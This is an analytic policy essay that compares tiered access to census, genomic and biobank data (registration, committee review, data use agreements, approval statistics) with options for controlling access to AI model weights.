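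The American Community Survey's tables for 2025 came out at the end of October 2026, six weeks late. In November, the Census Bureau's calendar still had no date for the next release, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, told the outlet that the survey's data are so rich that they may need "very, very aggressive coarsening and suppression".

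The UK relies more visibly on sampling. The Office for National Statistics gave the public a 1% sample of records from the 2021 census of England and Wales and licensed 5% samples to registered users. It keeps 10% samples on secure research platforms. A small sample protects people because an intruder who finds a record that matches someone can't be sure it belongs to that person.

### Release levels for a model

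An AI developer could set up a similar series of levels:

- Anyone may download a smaller model, or one trained without hazardous material. This takes the place of the public-use file.
- Users send text to the full model on the developer's servers and get text back. As with published tables, they see results and never the underlying file, though they can ask their own questions.
- Researchers write code, and the developer runs it on the real weights and returns the results, as a validation server does.
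- Approved researchers download the full weights. This is like a licensed file, except that the developer hasn't blurred anything.

The analogy is weakest at the first level, where a smaller model takes the place of a public-use file. A public-use file describes the same people as the confidential one, so Freiman and colleagues could count how often its errors mattered. A smaller model comes from a separate training run and may not have the ability being studied at all. Some findings will carry over to the large model, but nobody can put a figure such as 94% on how many without also running the study on the large model.

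A developer could make a noisy copy of a model by adding random numbers to its weights, but this wouldn't help much. In a survey, the individual records are sensitive and the research value lies mostly in patterns across thousands of them, so noise can hide the records while preserving the patterns. With a model, researchers often want to study the same capability that makes it dangerous. A little noise would leave that capability in place, and enough noise to destroy it would probably ruin the rest of the model too.

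The validation server carries over better to model weights, because the researcher's code only has to run on the practice file. A developer could release a file with the real model's layout but random weights. It would produce gibberish, but a researcher could use it to debug a program that reads the model's intermediate values. A small working model with the same design would be more useful, since the researcher could also see whether the results looked sensible.

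Slow turnaround would be a bigger problem for researchers studying a restricted model than it is for economists. Economists can often plan an analysis in advance and submit it once, but researchers probing an unfamiliar model choose each experiment based on the results of the last. If they could submit code only twice a month, 50 successive experiments would take more than two years, and openly available models might have caught up by then. The developer would therefore have to run code within minutes or hours. Its staff would also see every experiment, which is awkward if the research is meant to check the developer's own safety claims.

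The 2010 census also suggests a mistake a developer could make. The Bureau had separate rules for tables and records, although both came from the same confidential file and an outsider could reconstruct records from the tables. A developer might likewise approve a filtered model for download and hosted access to the full model, judging each safe on its own. A user could then collect the full model's answers on the subject that was filtered out and fine-tune the filtered model on them. Safeguards on the hosted model may block many of those answers. The developer can improve these safeguards later, but cannot change copies of the filtered model that people have already downloaded.

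## Registered access between open and controlled data

The versions of a survey differ mainly in how much detail they contain, but genomic repositories have also had to decide how much to find out about the person requesting data. For years they mostly chose between open access, where they asked the user nothing, and controlled access, where a committee reviewed every project. Registered access came later as a level in between. A user proves their identity and researcher status and accepts standard terms once, and nobody reviews the project.

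Registered access is for data that carry a small risk or that participants gave with some conditions. Committees handle requests for such data by hand, and *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* describes this work as hard to scale. A commenter in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* called the waits "egregious" and wanted temporary access in the meantime. Open release avoids the wait, but the provider doesn't know who has the data and can't hold anyone to the conditions.

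### How pooled results moved between levels

Genomic summary results, an example of data in this position, are statistics about a whole group, such as how common a DNA variant is among people with diabetes. dbGaP published them openly until 2008, when many people still assumed that pooling data hid the individuals in it.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it doesn't. At many positions in the genome, people carry one of two variants. Everyone has two copies of most of the genome, so a person's own frequency for one of the variants is 0, 0.5 or 1. For each position *j*, the method compares this figure with two others:

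D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

Y_j is the person's own frequency, M_j is the frequency in the pooled group, and Pop_j is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. D_j is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. The method then combines all the positions into one score:

T = average of D_j ÷ (standard deviation of D_j ÷ √s)

where s is the number of positions. T should be near zero for someone outside the pool and clearly positive for someone in it.

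For example, suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.30 in the reference population, and a study includes 200 people. If one of them has two copies of the variant, she raises the study's expected frequency from 0.30 to 0.3035, so D_j is 0.0035. This difference is too small to be useful by itself, because chance alone typically moves the study's frequency by about 0.023. But averaging over 500,000 independent positions would make the chance error about 700 times smaller, while her small effect on each position would remain. Neighbouring positions tend to vary together, which makes the method less powerful, but it still works.

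Homer and colleagues tested this on laboratory mixtures of DNA from two to more than 200 people and could detect individuals who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* objects that Homer and colleagues did not work out the statistical properties of their test in theory and sometimes blurred the difference between a sample and a population. The attack also requires the person's own genetic data. The attacker learns that the person was in a particular group, which may mean that the person has the disease under study.

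NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, closed public access to the pooled figures. The introduction to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) says reactions to the decision covered the full range of opinion. A Wellcome-funded consortium let researchers see its pooled figures if they registered, a milder requirement than project review.

NIH kept its own results under controlled access for ten years. In 2017 it proposed a "rapid-access" level, where users would click to accept an agreement and get the results at once. Jeffrey Barrett, a geneticist at the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute, objected in the comments that NIH (2022) compiled. He thought the risk was close to zero, so a click-through agreement couldn't reduce it and would make the results harder to redistribute through other websites. Another commenter wanted regular reviews of a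 sample of users to check that they behaved responsibly.

NIH's final policy was closer to Barrett's position. It replaced the rapid-access level with unrestricted access, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018). An institution could keep a study's results under controlled access by designating the study as sensitive, for instance because it covered an isolated population or a stigmatised condition. According to NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019), results from existing studies became open unless the institution contacted NIH by 1 May 2019.

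In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), Eric Green, the director of NIH's genome institute, defended the change. He knew of no case in which an outsider had matched a person to a study this way, except in research meant to show it was possible. Journals and public databases had kept publishing summary results throughout the closure, so attackers had some material to work with. As with UK Biobank, though, the absence of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. The better argument is that anyone who already has a person's genome learns little more from the attack. NIH also relied on public comments, and most of the 109 submissions in its 2017 compilation came from universities, hospitals, companies and research institutes. Many of these stood to benefit from the data, while participants bore the risk.

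The decision was probably right for most studies, but ten years is a long time to withhold low-risk statistics.

### The three steps of registration

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international coalition that develops standards for sharing genomic data, worked out a fuller version of registration. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) divides it into three steps.

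1. Authentication: the user proves who they are. They give their name, position, employer and work contact details, and the employer confirms that they are a researcher. A researcher whose employer has already confirmed them can also vouch for a colleague, such as a student with no publications. Other registered users can see who vouched for whom.
2. Attestation: the user agrees to seven standard statements. These include promises to keep the data secure, to respect the limits of participants' consent and not to try to identify anyone. A user may get written permission for exceptions, for example to study privacy risks.
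3. Authorization: the provider's software gives the user access according to their role. It doesn't consider what they plan to do.

Clinicians can register too, with a professional licence number. Dyke and colleagues considered accepting publications as evidence of researcher status, but worried about journals that publish almost anything. They also considered publishing a short plain-language description of each user's plans, but left this out of the model for now.

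Most of the judgement therefore falls to employers. Dyke and colleagues found that deciding which organisations to trust is often harder than checking an individual's identity and role. Someone also has to notice when a user changes jobs and withdraw access that no longer fits. Dyke and colleagues expect that after any wrongdoing somebody would contact the employer, which would discipline the researcher much as it would for plagiarism. That may work for a university that cares about its reputation, but the employer doesn't sign an agreement with the data provider that would oblige it to act.

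A researcher who uses several repositories would normally have to prove the same things to each one. The coalition addressed this with the Passport, a machine-readable credential that it approved as a standard in 2019. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) explains that a Passport contains digitally signed statements called visas. The five types of visa cover researcher status, accepted terms, the user's employer and role, permissions from data access committees, and links between the user's accounts.

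When a committee approves a researcher's request for a dataset, it records the decision, and an issuing service turns the record into a signed visa. When the researcher logs in, another service collects her visas into a Passport. The platform that holds the data checks the signatures and lets her in. Every visa has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it earlier, for example if she moves to another university.

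dbGaP and its European counterpart already support Passports, although *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* notes that a tool for fetching data from the European archive still lacked them. AI developers could accept the same kind of credential, so that a university confirmed a researcher once rather than separately for every company. But a Passport only passes on somebody else's decision, and it is no more reliable than the check behind it. Shared credentials would also make a hijacked account more valuable, because it might open several developers' models at once.

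### Registration in All of Us

All of Us is an NIH programme that collects health records, survey answers and DNA from adult volunteers across the United States. *Population-scale Long-read Sequencing in the All of Us Research Program* describes its three levels of access:

- The Public Tier contains only aggregate data, which anyone can browse online.
- The Registered Tier contains records on individuals, drawn from health records, surveys, wearable devices and physical measurements.
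- The Controlled Tier adds genomic data, some demographic details that the Registered Tier leaves out, and the true dates of events. *Characterizing rurality using the All of Us Research Program data* also lists the first three digits of participants' postal codes.

Researchers at universities, other nonprofit institutions and healthcare organisations can apply for the two upper tiers. Their institution must first sign a Data Use and Registration Agreement, which fills the gap in Dyke and colleagues' model. According to *Comparative analysis of fatigue and mental health*, the researcher then has to create an account with two-factor login, verify their identity through Login.gov or ID.me, take a course on responsible research, and sign a code of conduct that forbids re-identification.

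The programme calls this a data passport because it authorises a person, who can then start projects without separate approval for each one. The name "Controlled Tier" is therefore a little misleading, since controlled access usually means approval for a named project, and this tier works more like a stricter form of registered access. The institution's agreement partly substitutes for the committee by making an organisation answerable for the user, but it can't replace a judgement about whether a particular study is a good idea.

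All of Us can share detailed records this freely partly because researchers analyse them on its secure platform, the Researcher Workbench. The programme is therefore weak evidence that registration is a suitable way to control downloads.

In a draft policy, NIH (2025) proposed that individual genomes and several other kinds of human data should normally go through controlled access. Registering users would not be enough, because the draft requires a review of each request before access. However, NIH suggested that genomic summary results typically shouldn't need such controls.

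### Click-through gates for model weights

Some AI developers already require users to fill in a form to get their models' weights. Hugging Face, a website that hosts over two million models, lets a developer "gate" a model so that users must request access. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, approval is automatic by default once the user has shared their personal information. Developers can choose to approve requests by hand instead. On the equivalent form for datasets, described in Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, the user also accepts the owner's terms, and the owner can add questions or tick boxes.

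Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* describes how to get access to Llama 2, an older language model from Meta. The user reads the licence, fills in some details and ticks a box, and should receive an email granting access within one working day.

| | Model of Dyke and colleagues | All of Us | Hugging Face gate on default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Employer or registered colleague confirms researcher status | Identity service, plus an agreement with the institution | An account and whatever the user enters |
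| Attestation | Seven standard statements | Course and code of conduct | The developer's terms |
| Authorization | By role | By tier | Automatic |
| What withdrawing access achieves | Stops further access, but leaves any downloads | Shuts the user out of the platform | Stops further downloads, but leaves existing copies |

A gate on default settings therefore handles attestation properly but includes hardly any authentication. The software also completes the third step by letting the user in, but it doesn't rely on any verified fact about them. Someone with a false name and a new email address could accept the terms as easily as an honest researcher. Dyke and colleagues warned that details users supply about themselves provide little accountability.

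Manual approval can be stricter, but the result depends on what the developer checks. In 2026, the independent researcher landrock0720 asked Meta to reconsider after it refused access to SAM 3.1, a model that picks out objects in images (*Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*). The researcher wanted to label pictures of industrial materials. The request looks harmless, but an applicant without an employer has few ways to prove that. One refusal doesn't show that Meta's screening is poor.

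A gate also stops working if somebody posts an ungated copy. When a user complained in the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* about the wait for some Llama models, a reply suggested looking for ungated versions uploaded by another account. Barrett disliked click-through agreements because they would hinder redistribution. But preventing redistribution is the main purpose of restricting weights, and a click-through gate doesn't achieve it.

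### Which models registration would suit

When every user downloads an identical file, registration alone can't identify who leaked it, although it is often justified as a way to do so. If 5,000 people downloaded the same weights and a copy appeared online, the provider would have 5,000 names and nothing in the file to show which of them leaked it. Dean Snyder of Johns Hopkins suggested to NIH in 2017 that every genomic file should carry a header listing its previous owners, but a dishonest holder could delete the header. A developer could make tiny changes to each copy of the weights so that it can recognise the copy later, although a leaker might be able to obscure these changes with further training.

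Another problem is that registration is meant to admit many more people than a committee would. In the earlier invented example comparing leaked health records with leaked weights, 100 holders, each with a 1% chance of leaking in a year, produced about one leak a year. With 5,000 registered holders, each one's chance would have to fall to 0.02% to keep the total the same. An identity check may make people more careful, but it seems unlikely to cut their chance of leaking to a fiftieth of what it was.

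Registration suits weights that could do only limited damage if misused. Reasonable candidates include a language model that open models have nearly matched and a protein model like ESM-2, for which there is little evidence of danger. The developer would know whom to contact about a flaw, and the terms would remind honest users what they shouldn't do. Barrett's objection also applies here. If the risk is close to zero, the form is only a nuisance and the developer might as well publish the weights.

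That leaves a fairly narrow band of models, mostly new ones whose risks the developer hasn't finished assessing. Registration has one clear advantage for these models, which is that the developer can still open them later, whereas it can't recall a model that is already open. The developer should also commit to a date, perhaps six months away, when it will either publish the weights or explain why not. Otherwise a temporary precaution could easily last as long as NIH's did.

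Project review makes more sense for a model with strong cyber capabilities that open models lack, at least if users will download it. Supporters of registration can fairly reply that people can do anything with the weights once they have them, whatever the committee approved, so review adds delay without much control. They may be right that a thorough identity check is worth more than a well-written research plan. But a committee can also turn away applicants who don't need the full weights, and for such a model, keeping the number of copies small is worth some delay.

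The choice is less stark if the weights stay on the developer's platform. A developer could then copy All of Us by letting registered researchers use models without downloading them. It would also need a way to admit people without an institution, since some people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour work alone. Dyke and colleagues propose sending unusual applicants to a data access committee, which would assess the person instead of a project. This seems a sensible use of a committee's time if most other users can register without one.

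## Reviewing applications: criteria, approval rates and delay

Registration establishes who a user is. Project review also assesses what the user plans to do, which means more work for both applicants and reviewers. Suppose an associate professor of epidemiology wants to find out why only some people with diabetes develop kidney disease. dbGaP, UK Biobank and the statistical agencies all hold data that might help her, but they would ask quite different questions before letting her use it.

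### An application to dbGaP

The professor can apply because she is a permanent, senior employee who supervises her own staff and is responsible for what they do with the data. NIH lets her postdoc work on the project, but the postdoc can't request the data. The professor logs in with an NIH account, chooses datasets and writes a statement of how she will use them. She also has to name an IT director at her university.

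The form then goes to the university's signing official, who can send it back for changes. Once the official co-signs it, the dataset's data access committee reviews it. NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)* explains that some committees serve one NIH institute, others several institutes with similar interests, and a few handle a single research programme such as The Cancer Genome Atlas. If the professor wants data from three institutes, she may need three approvals. Committee members are federal employees, according to a 2014 review of dbGaP's first seven years by Paltoo, Rodriguez and Feolo.

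The committee compares her statement with the limits on each dataset, which come from what the participants agreed to. Suppose she asks for data from three studies. Participants in the first agreed to any kind of research, those in the second only to diabetes research, and those in the third only to heart disease research. She should get the first dataset but not the third. For the second, the committee has to decide whether kidney disease in diabetics counts as diabetes research, and it may ask her to rewrite the statement to make the connection clear. Some datasets also require a letter from her university's ethics board.

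The review consists mostly of comparing the proposed use of the data with the limits on that use. NIH's *Data Access Committees (DACs) Charge and Roster* (2008) told the committees to decide whether a request conforms to NIH's policy, any rules of the particular programme and the limits on the data. NCBI, the NIH centre that runs the database, likewise says the review is meant to confirm that the proposed use is consistent with those limits. The committee doesn't have to decide whether the study is any good or whether the applicant will follow the proposal.

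There is an exception for harm. A committee can ask for more information if it worries that a study might stigmatise a group of people. The agreement that applicants accept goes further and allows NIH to reject a request over significant potential harm to participants, their families, their communities or US national security, "or for any reason at NIH's discretion". But the committee would have to recognise a dangerous project from the applicant's own description, and a person planning to misuse the data would presumably describe something harmless.

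### An application to UK Biobank

UK Biobank first checks the applicant's institution, which must show a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that follows international regulations and isn't under UK, US or EU sanctions. Its access team then checks the applicant's background and link to the institution, and runs their name through sanctions-screening software.

UK Biobank (2026) asks applicants for a summary of their research, the level of data they need and any new variables they expect to produce. They must confirm that the work is health-related and in the public interest, and agree to publish their findings. Ethox, an ethics centre in Oxford, reviews applications, and its director attends meetings of the Access Committee. The Access Committee refers some cases to an ethics committee or to a group of participants. Applicants covered by UK Biobank's general ethics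 approval don't need separate approval from a research ethics committee.

"Health-related research in the public interest" is a broad test, and the charity has widened what it can cover. At first, applicants had to name a hypothesis and received only the data needed to test it. In 2016 and 2017, when genetic data became available, the Access Committee began to accept exploratory projects, which received less specific datasets. This was sensible for genetics, where researchers often scan the whole genome without knowing which part matters, but it also meant that approving a purpose placed less of a limit on the data a researcher received.

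UK Biobank partly makes up for this later by comparing researchers' publications with the projects it approved. It also checks whether the authors include the people registered on the project. The comparison can reveal that someone has moved to another subject, but only if they publish the results.

Vetting also covers only the people named on the application. The lead researchers on two of the three projects linked to the April 2026 sale listings blamed unregistered colleagues who had used a registered researcher's account. A stricter review of the applications would probably have approved the same projects. The charity's oversight committee still ordered a review of the whole access procedure, which seems right because the procedure could fail in many other ways.

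### Applications to statistical agencies

US federal statistical agencies share an application portal, but the agency responsible for the data decides whether to approve each application. The Census Bureau must find that a project using its own confidential records would benefit the Bureau's programmes, because the law gives outsiders access only to help with the Bureau's work. Reviewers also consider scientific merit, feasibility, whether the project needs confidential records, and the risk that the results would reveal someone's information. The researcher then goes through a background check and takes an oath of secrecy to gain what the Bureau calls special sworn status.

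The UK accredits people and projects separately. The professor would need a suitable degree or several years of quantitative research experience, and would have to pass a test on handling confidential data. A panel would decide whether her project served the public good and met ethical standards. She wouldn't have to prove her qualifications again for her next project.

| | Main test for the project | Main test for the person |
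|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | Fit with participants' consent | Seniority and a signature from the institution |
| UK Biobank | Health-related and in the public interest | Institution's record, affiliation and sanctions lists |
| US research data centers | Benefit to the agency, merit, feasibility and need | Background check and oath |
| UK accreditation | Public good and ethics | Qualifications, training and a test |

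None of these procedures does much to establish whether applicants are lying about their purpose. A background check comes closest, but it can only find problems already on record. The American data centers do ask whether the applicant needs the confidential records, and a developer could ask almost the same question about model weights.

### How many requests succeed

The available figures on approvals come from American health data, and most of them are old.

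| Data | Period | Requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six early genetic studies in dbGaP | 2007–2011 | 945 | 749 (79%) |
| All of dbGaP | From 2007 to some time before July 2018 | 30,374 | 20,272 (67%) |
| PLCO cancer screening trial | November 2012–October 2016 | 215 | 199 (93%) |
| NLST lung screening trial | November 2012–October 2016 | 240 | 214 (89%) |

The figures for all of dbGaP come from undated NIH slides. They must predate July 2018, because NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 42,292 approvals by then. Committees return some requests for revision, and others must still have been waiting when NIH made the count, so the third of requests that were not approved should not all be counted as refusals.

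Resubmissions also complicate approval rates. When a committee rejects a request, it explains why, and the researcher can fix the problem and try again. Suppose ten researchers apply, three are rejected, and all three succeed on a second attempt. If each attempt counts as a request, the approval rate is 10 out of 13, or 77%, even though all ten researchers got the data.

The two cancer trials belong to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which is part of NIH but took these requests through its own website. *PLCO* covered prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that most of the unsuccessful requests had aims that reviewers thought the available data couldn't support.

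dbGaP's common reasons for rejection are more bureaucratic. NIH lists ethics letters that don't meet the requirements, research statements that don't match the limits on the data, and mistakes about personnel. An applicant can fail by listing a collaborator from another institution, by naming herself as the IT director, or by giving a personal email address for the signing official. Some of these rules have a security purpose, since a request signed from a private email account could be a forgery. But they mostly catch honest people who filled in the form wrongly.

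### How long review takes

The committee for the six early studies approved requests a median of 14 days after receipt in 2007 and 8 days in 2011. Later evidence shows that waits varied widely between committees. In comments that NIH (2017) compiled, Manish Gala of Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that several committees handled requests in one to three business days, while applicants to an NCI committee had recently been waiting two months. Under its charter, that committee was supposed to review requests within 21 business days.

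Gala was an unhappy user, and his figures aren't a systematic measurement. But if they are roughly right, the long wait probably had more to do with staffing and the number of requests than with the difficulty of the decisions, because the committees all had the same basic task of comparing a statement with a set of limits. Cancer data may have had more complicated limits, but that seems unlikely to explain a wait of two months instead of three days.

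More recent papers estimate waiting times in their data availability notes. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* gives several weeks for an answer from the NIH committee. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives three to nine weeks for data from three large heart and women's health studies, which also require a proposal and ethics approval. These are authors' estimates for particular datasets, so they can't show whether dbGaP as a whole has become slower.

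Approval lasts one year, and researchers who need longer have to apply for renewal. Gala reported the same two-month delay for renewals. Haixu Tang of Indiana University thought the first application was fine but found it "a bit painful" to involve the university administration every year, and suggested a simpler process for less sensitive data. Heping Zhang of Yale complained about the number of committees and wanted a single committee to handle renewals for people using several datasets.

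NIH has partly done this. Its *Central DAC Charge and Roster* describes a central committee for datasets whose participants agreed to general research use. Requests for these datasets are the easiest to review because almost any research purpose fits. Requests for datasets with narrower limits still go to separate committees.

### Burden and unequal access

Russ Altman of Stanford complained that applying for dbGaP data had left his students and postdocs tired and discouraged, and that the database had therefore had much less impact than it could have. He called it a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out, though he admitted that this wasn't literally true. He also recognised that NIH couldn't simply drop the rules, many of which came from promises in old consent forms.

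The forms may be the smaller part of the problem. Federal Register (2026) reports an estimate that people who submit data to dbGaP or request data from it will together spend 9,784 hours a year on the forms, equivalent to about five people working full time. At the roughly 3,800 requests a year that NIH approved up to 2018, that would be less than three hours per approved request.

Ben Burkley of the University of Florida told NIH that his institution had to hire someone to handle the downloaded files, and that he had dissuaded other people from using dbGaP. A large university can more easily afford this than a small college, which may also have no separate IT director to name on the application. A researcher without an institution has no signing official.

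Security rules add to the inequality. In NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), Lucina Uddin of UCLA argued that scientists in poorer settings can't easily meet the federal security standard that NIH wants for controlled data, and she thought the rule effectively prevented sharing. Susan Tapert of UC San Diego, who leads several large NIH-funded studies, supported protecting participants but objected to applying the full standard to every institution. The government wrote the standard for sensitive information that could affect national security, and she considered it excessive for records without names.

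NIH argues that it must also follow national security directives. In the same Federal Register notice, it promises that new online systems will both comply with them and reduce administrative work. Better software may well save applicants some time, but small colleges will still have to pay for secure servers.

Uddin and Tapert make a good case for brain scans and similar data, where a leak usually does limited harm, but their argument is much weaker for a dangerous model. A thief would target the worst-protected copy, so lowering the standard for poorer institutions would put everyone at risk. A developer that cares about fairness would do better to let researchers at those institutions work on its own servers. Tang proposed something similar for genomic data in 2017. Authorised users would submit programs, and the provider would check them for malicious code, run them and inspect the results.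 He thought that people who only wanted to run simple queries could register through a simpler process.

Review also burdens the custodian. UK Biobank receives about 750 support requests from researchers in a typical week, and 35% of them, or about 260, concern applications and registration. Answering these requests is in addition to the work of assessing each project's merits.

### Matching requests to consent by computer

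Much of a dbGaP committee's work is repetitive, and a computer could do some of it. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* cites work by Rahimzadeh and colleagues on automated decision support for committees. The basic method is to describe the dataset and the request in standard codes and compare them.

For the professor's project, a program could work like this:

1. The institution that deposits a dataset records the permitted uses, for example "diabetes research" and "non-profit users only".
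2. The professor codes her request as "diabetic kidney disease" and "non-profit".
3. The program looks up "diabetic kidney disease" in a medical vocabulary and finds it listed under diabetes.
4. It checks the remaining conditions and recommends approval. If a code is missing or ambiguous, it passes the request to a person.

This would also make decisions more consistent, since two committees might disagree about whether kidney disease counts. But old consent forms can be hard to translate into codes. If a form allows research "into diabetes and its causes", for example, somebody still has to decide whether that includes complications. Projects that develop statistical methods are also hard to classify, because they may not be about any disease. They made up 26% of the proposed uses for the six early dbGaP studies.

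An overall agreement rate can be a misleading measure of such a program. The reviewers of the PLCO trial approved 93% of requests, so a program that approved every request would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The 16 requests they didn't approve are the informative cases. A test should therefore report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, and include enough refusals to make the second figure reliable.

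Even perfect agreement with a committee wouldn't protect against a dishonest applicant, because the applicant chooses the codes. That weakness may be acceptable for genomic data, since the committee also relies on the applicant's description of the request. For model weights, there is also no participant consent to match a request against.

### What a high approval rate means

A committee may approve 90% of applications because most unsuitable ones never reach it. The limits on each dataset are public, so researchers can avoid asking for data they won't get. The signing official can stop a bad request before the committee sees it, and the long form probably discourages people who aren't serious. A committee that approves almost everything without scrutiny could also have a 90% approval rate, so the rate alone doesn't show how careful the review is.

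The published reasons for refusal partly support this explanation, because they show that the applicants refused were confused rather than malicious. But they also show that the committees weren't really looking for malice, so we would expect few refusals for dishonesty even if some applicants were dishonest.

The approval rate doesn't show whether a committee catches people who plan to misuse the material. Suppose that, of 1,000 applications, 100 have faulty paperwork or impossible aims and another two come from people who plan misuse. A committee that rejects all 102 and approves the rest has an approval rate of 89.8%. A committee that rejects only the 100 faulty applications has a rate of 90%, although it has failed completely at the task that would matter most for a dangerous model.

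For a better measure, the organisation could have trusted outsiders submit false applications, with invented purposes or misleading accounts of who will use the file, and count how many are approved. These tests would annoy the reviewers, and a small number would give only a rough estimate, but they would still be more informative than another decade of approval statistics.

### A committee for model weights

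The professor's application to dbGaP is fairly easy to judge because her participants' consent provides a standard. A committee reviewing applications for model weights would first have to write its own standard. "AI safety research" would be too broad, much as "health-related research" is. For example, a researcher might want to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a hacking skill that the developer tried to remove. This is a legitimate safety test, but it requires doing what an attacker would do, and if the skill is restored, the researcher will have a more dangerous model than the one the developer lent out.

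The committee would need to ask more specific questions about such a project. Could the researcher get the same answer from a weaker model, or by using the model on the developer's servers? Which skills will the experiment restore or improve? Who will be able to use the altered model, and will the published paper include enough detail for others to repeat the attack? A university's ethics board probably could not answer these questions. NIH chose its central committee's members for their knowledge of science, bioethics and research on human subjects, which suits them to judge whether a study respects consent. A committee reviewing a cyber model would also need a member who has written working attacks, and one reviewing a biological model would need a member who understands how pathogens cause disease.

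Developers would need help assessing applicants as well as the science. UK Biobank has discussed certain categories of applicants with the National Protective Security Authority, a British government body that advises on security threats. A developer could make a similar arrangement, though it would have to watch for unfairness. Officials may have good reasons to suspect an institution but be unable to disclose them, which would leave the applicant unable to respond.

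An AI company should not copy NIH's right to refuse a request for any reason. The company has an interest in keeping out researchers who might embarrass it, and that right would let it do so without admitting it. Reviewers from outside the company should make the decision, or at least hear appeals. They should also give their reasons in writing, as dbGaP's committees do, unless the reasons would help an attacker.

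A developer would have less time to review applications than NIH does. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, a two-month review of a newly released model would use up between 29% and 50% of the period in which restricted access matters. The eight-day median from 2011 would be tolerable, but those reviewers had an easier question to answer. A developer could get closer to eight days by checking institutions and people before the model is ready, so that the committee only has to consider the project.

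## Agreements, audits and sanctions

After a committee approves a project, the researcher's institution must sign a data use agreement, which sets out what the institution may do with the data, how it must protect them, and what the custodian can do about a breach. NIH calls its version a Data Use Certification, and UK Biobank calls its version a Material Transfer Agreement. Reviewers mostly trust what applicants tell them, so the custodian depends on this contract to hold applicants to what they said.

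### What the two agreements require

The agreement that NIH introduced in January 2025 and UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) cover much the same ground.

| Term | NIH (2025 version) | UK Biobank (2022 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | NIH, the institution and the lead researcher | UK Biobank and the institution |
| Permitted use | The project described in the request | The approved project |
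| Passing data on | Only with NIH's written approval, and never for money | Forbidden, apart from affiliates and hired data processors |
| Security | NIH's security guide and the institution's own rules | The standard one would reasonably expect for valuable confidential data, plus an annex of measures |
| Reporting an incident | Within 24 hours, with a written report three business days later | Within 24 hours, including suspected near misses |
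| Publication | Encouraged | Reasonable efforts to publish within six months of finishing, and return of the underlying results |
| Inspection | NIH may investigate incidents | Audit after a suspected serious incident, at most once a year |
| Liability | Each side answers for its own activities | Limited to the access fee, but unlimited for unauthorised sharing |
| Length | One year, renewable | Normally three years, extendable |

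UK Biobank has moved responsibility away from the individual researcher. Its *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012) made the lead researcher a party alongside the institution. By 2022 the researcher signed only to confirm having read the terms, and the institution was responsible for everything its staff did. This makes sense for collecting damages, because few professors could pay much. But the person who works most closely with the data has made no promise that UK Biobank could enforce in court.

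Each institution in a project needs its own contract, since neither custodian lets one institution sign for another. Outside computing firms are an exception. An institution may hire one to process UK Biobank data if it first checks the firm's record and accepts responsibility for what the firm does. The contract cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that misused Facebook users' data, as an example of a firm that wouldn't qualify. A weights licence would need a similar clause, because a university borrowing a large model would often have to rent computers to run it. The developer would be wise to approve the firms itself rather than leave this to the university.

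UK Biobank's limit on an institution's liability disappears if the institution shares data without permission, tries to identify participants or causes a security incident. UK Biobank would still have to prove its loss. Participants can't enforce the contract, because it gives rights only to its parties. In a weights licence, the same clause would exclude nearly everyone a leak might hurt. Unlimited liability wouldn't help them much either, because no university could pay for an attack like the one in the earlier invented example, which cost £10 billion.

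NIH and UK Biobank both set a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but NIH counts from when someone identifies the incident, whereas UK Biobank counts from when the institution has reasonable grounds to suspect one. UK Biobank also forbids institutions to delay a report because they are still investigating. Its rule is better for model weights, where a few days' warning could matter a great deal.

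However, the institution also needs UK Biobank's written consent to announce an incident or tell a regulator, unless the law requires disclosure. There is some reason for this, since early accounts of a breach are often wrong. But an AI developer shouldn't copy the clause, because outsiders need time to defend themselves if a dangerous model leaks, and the developer may be embarrassed enough to keep quiet.

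UK Biobank's publication terms are more useful. Researchers normally don't need its approval to publish, but they send it a copy two weeks beforehand and warn it about anything likely to cause controversy. UK Biobank can then comment. A developer with the same terms could use the two weeks to ask researchers to remove details that would help an attacker, without gaining a veto over criticism of its model.

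NIH also posts each lead researcher's name, institution and project description online. This is an easy way to let the public see who has access to genomic data, but for model weights it would give thieves a list of places to break into. A developer could publish the project descriptions immediately and the names after access ends.

### NIH's stricter rules since 2024

NIH's 2025 agreement adds several duties. Institutions now certify that they have described the research truthfully. They must also tell NIH within 24 hours if they realise that a project could seriously harm participants, their communities or national security. Under the previous agreement, institutions followed NIH's security guide and declared that their own IT rules were adequate. The new agreement omits that declaration.

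Since January 2025 the guide has required NIST SP 800-171, a standard the US government wrote for sensitive government information on outside organisations' computers. It covers areas such as who can log in, what activity the system records and how staff respond to incidents. Uddin and Tapert criticised this standard as too heavy for many institutions. Because the standard is in the guide, NIH can change it without rewriting the contract. But institutions still vouch for their own compliance, so they may respond to a demanding standard by signing that they meet it without securing their servers.

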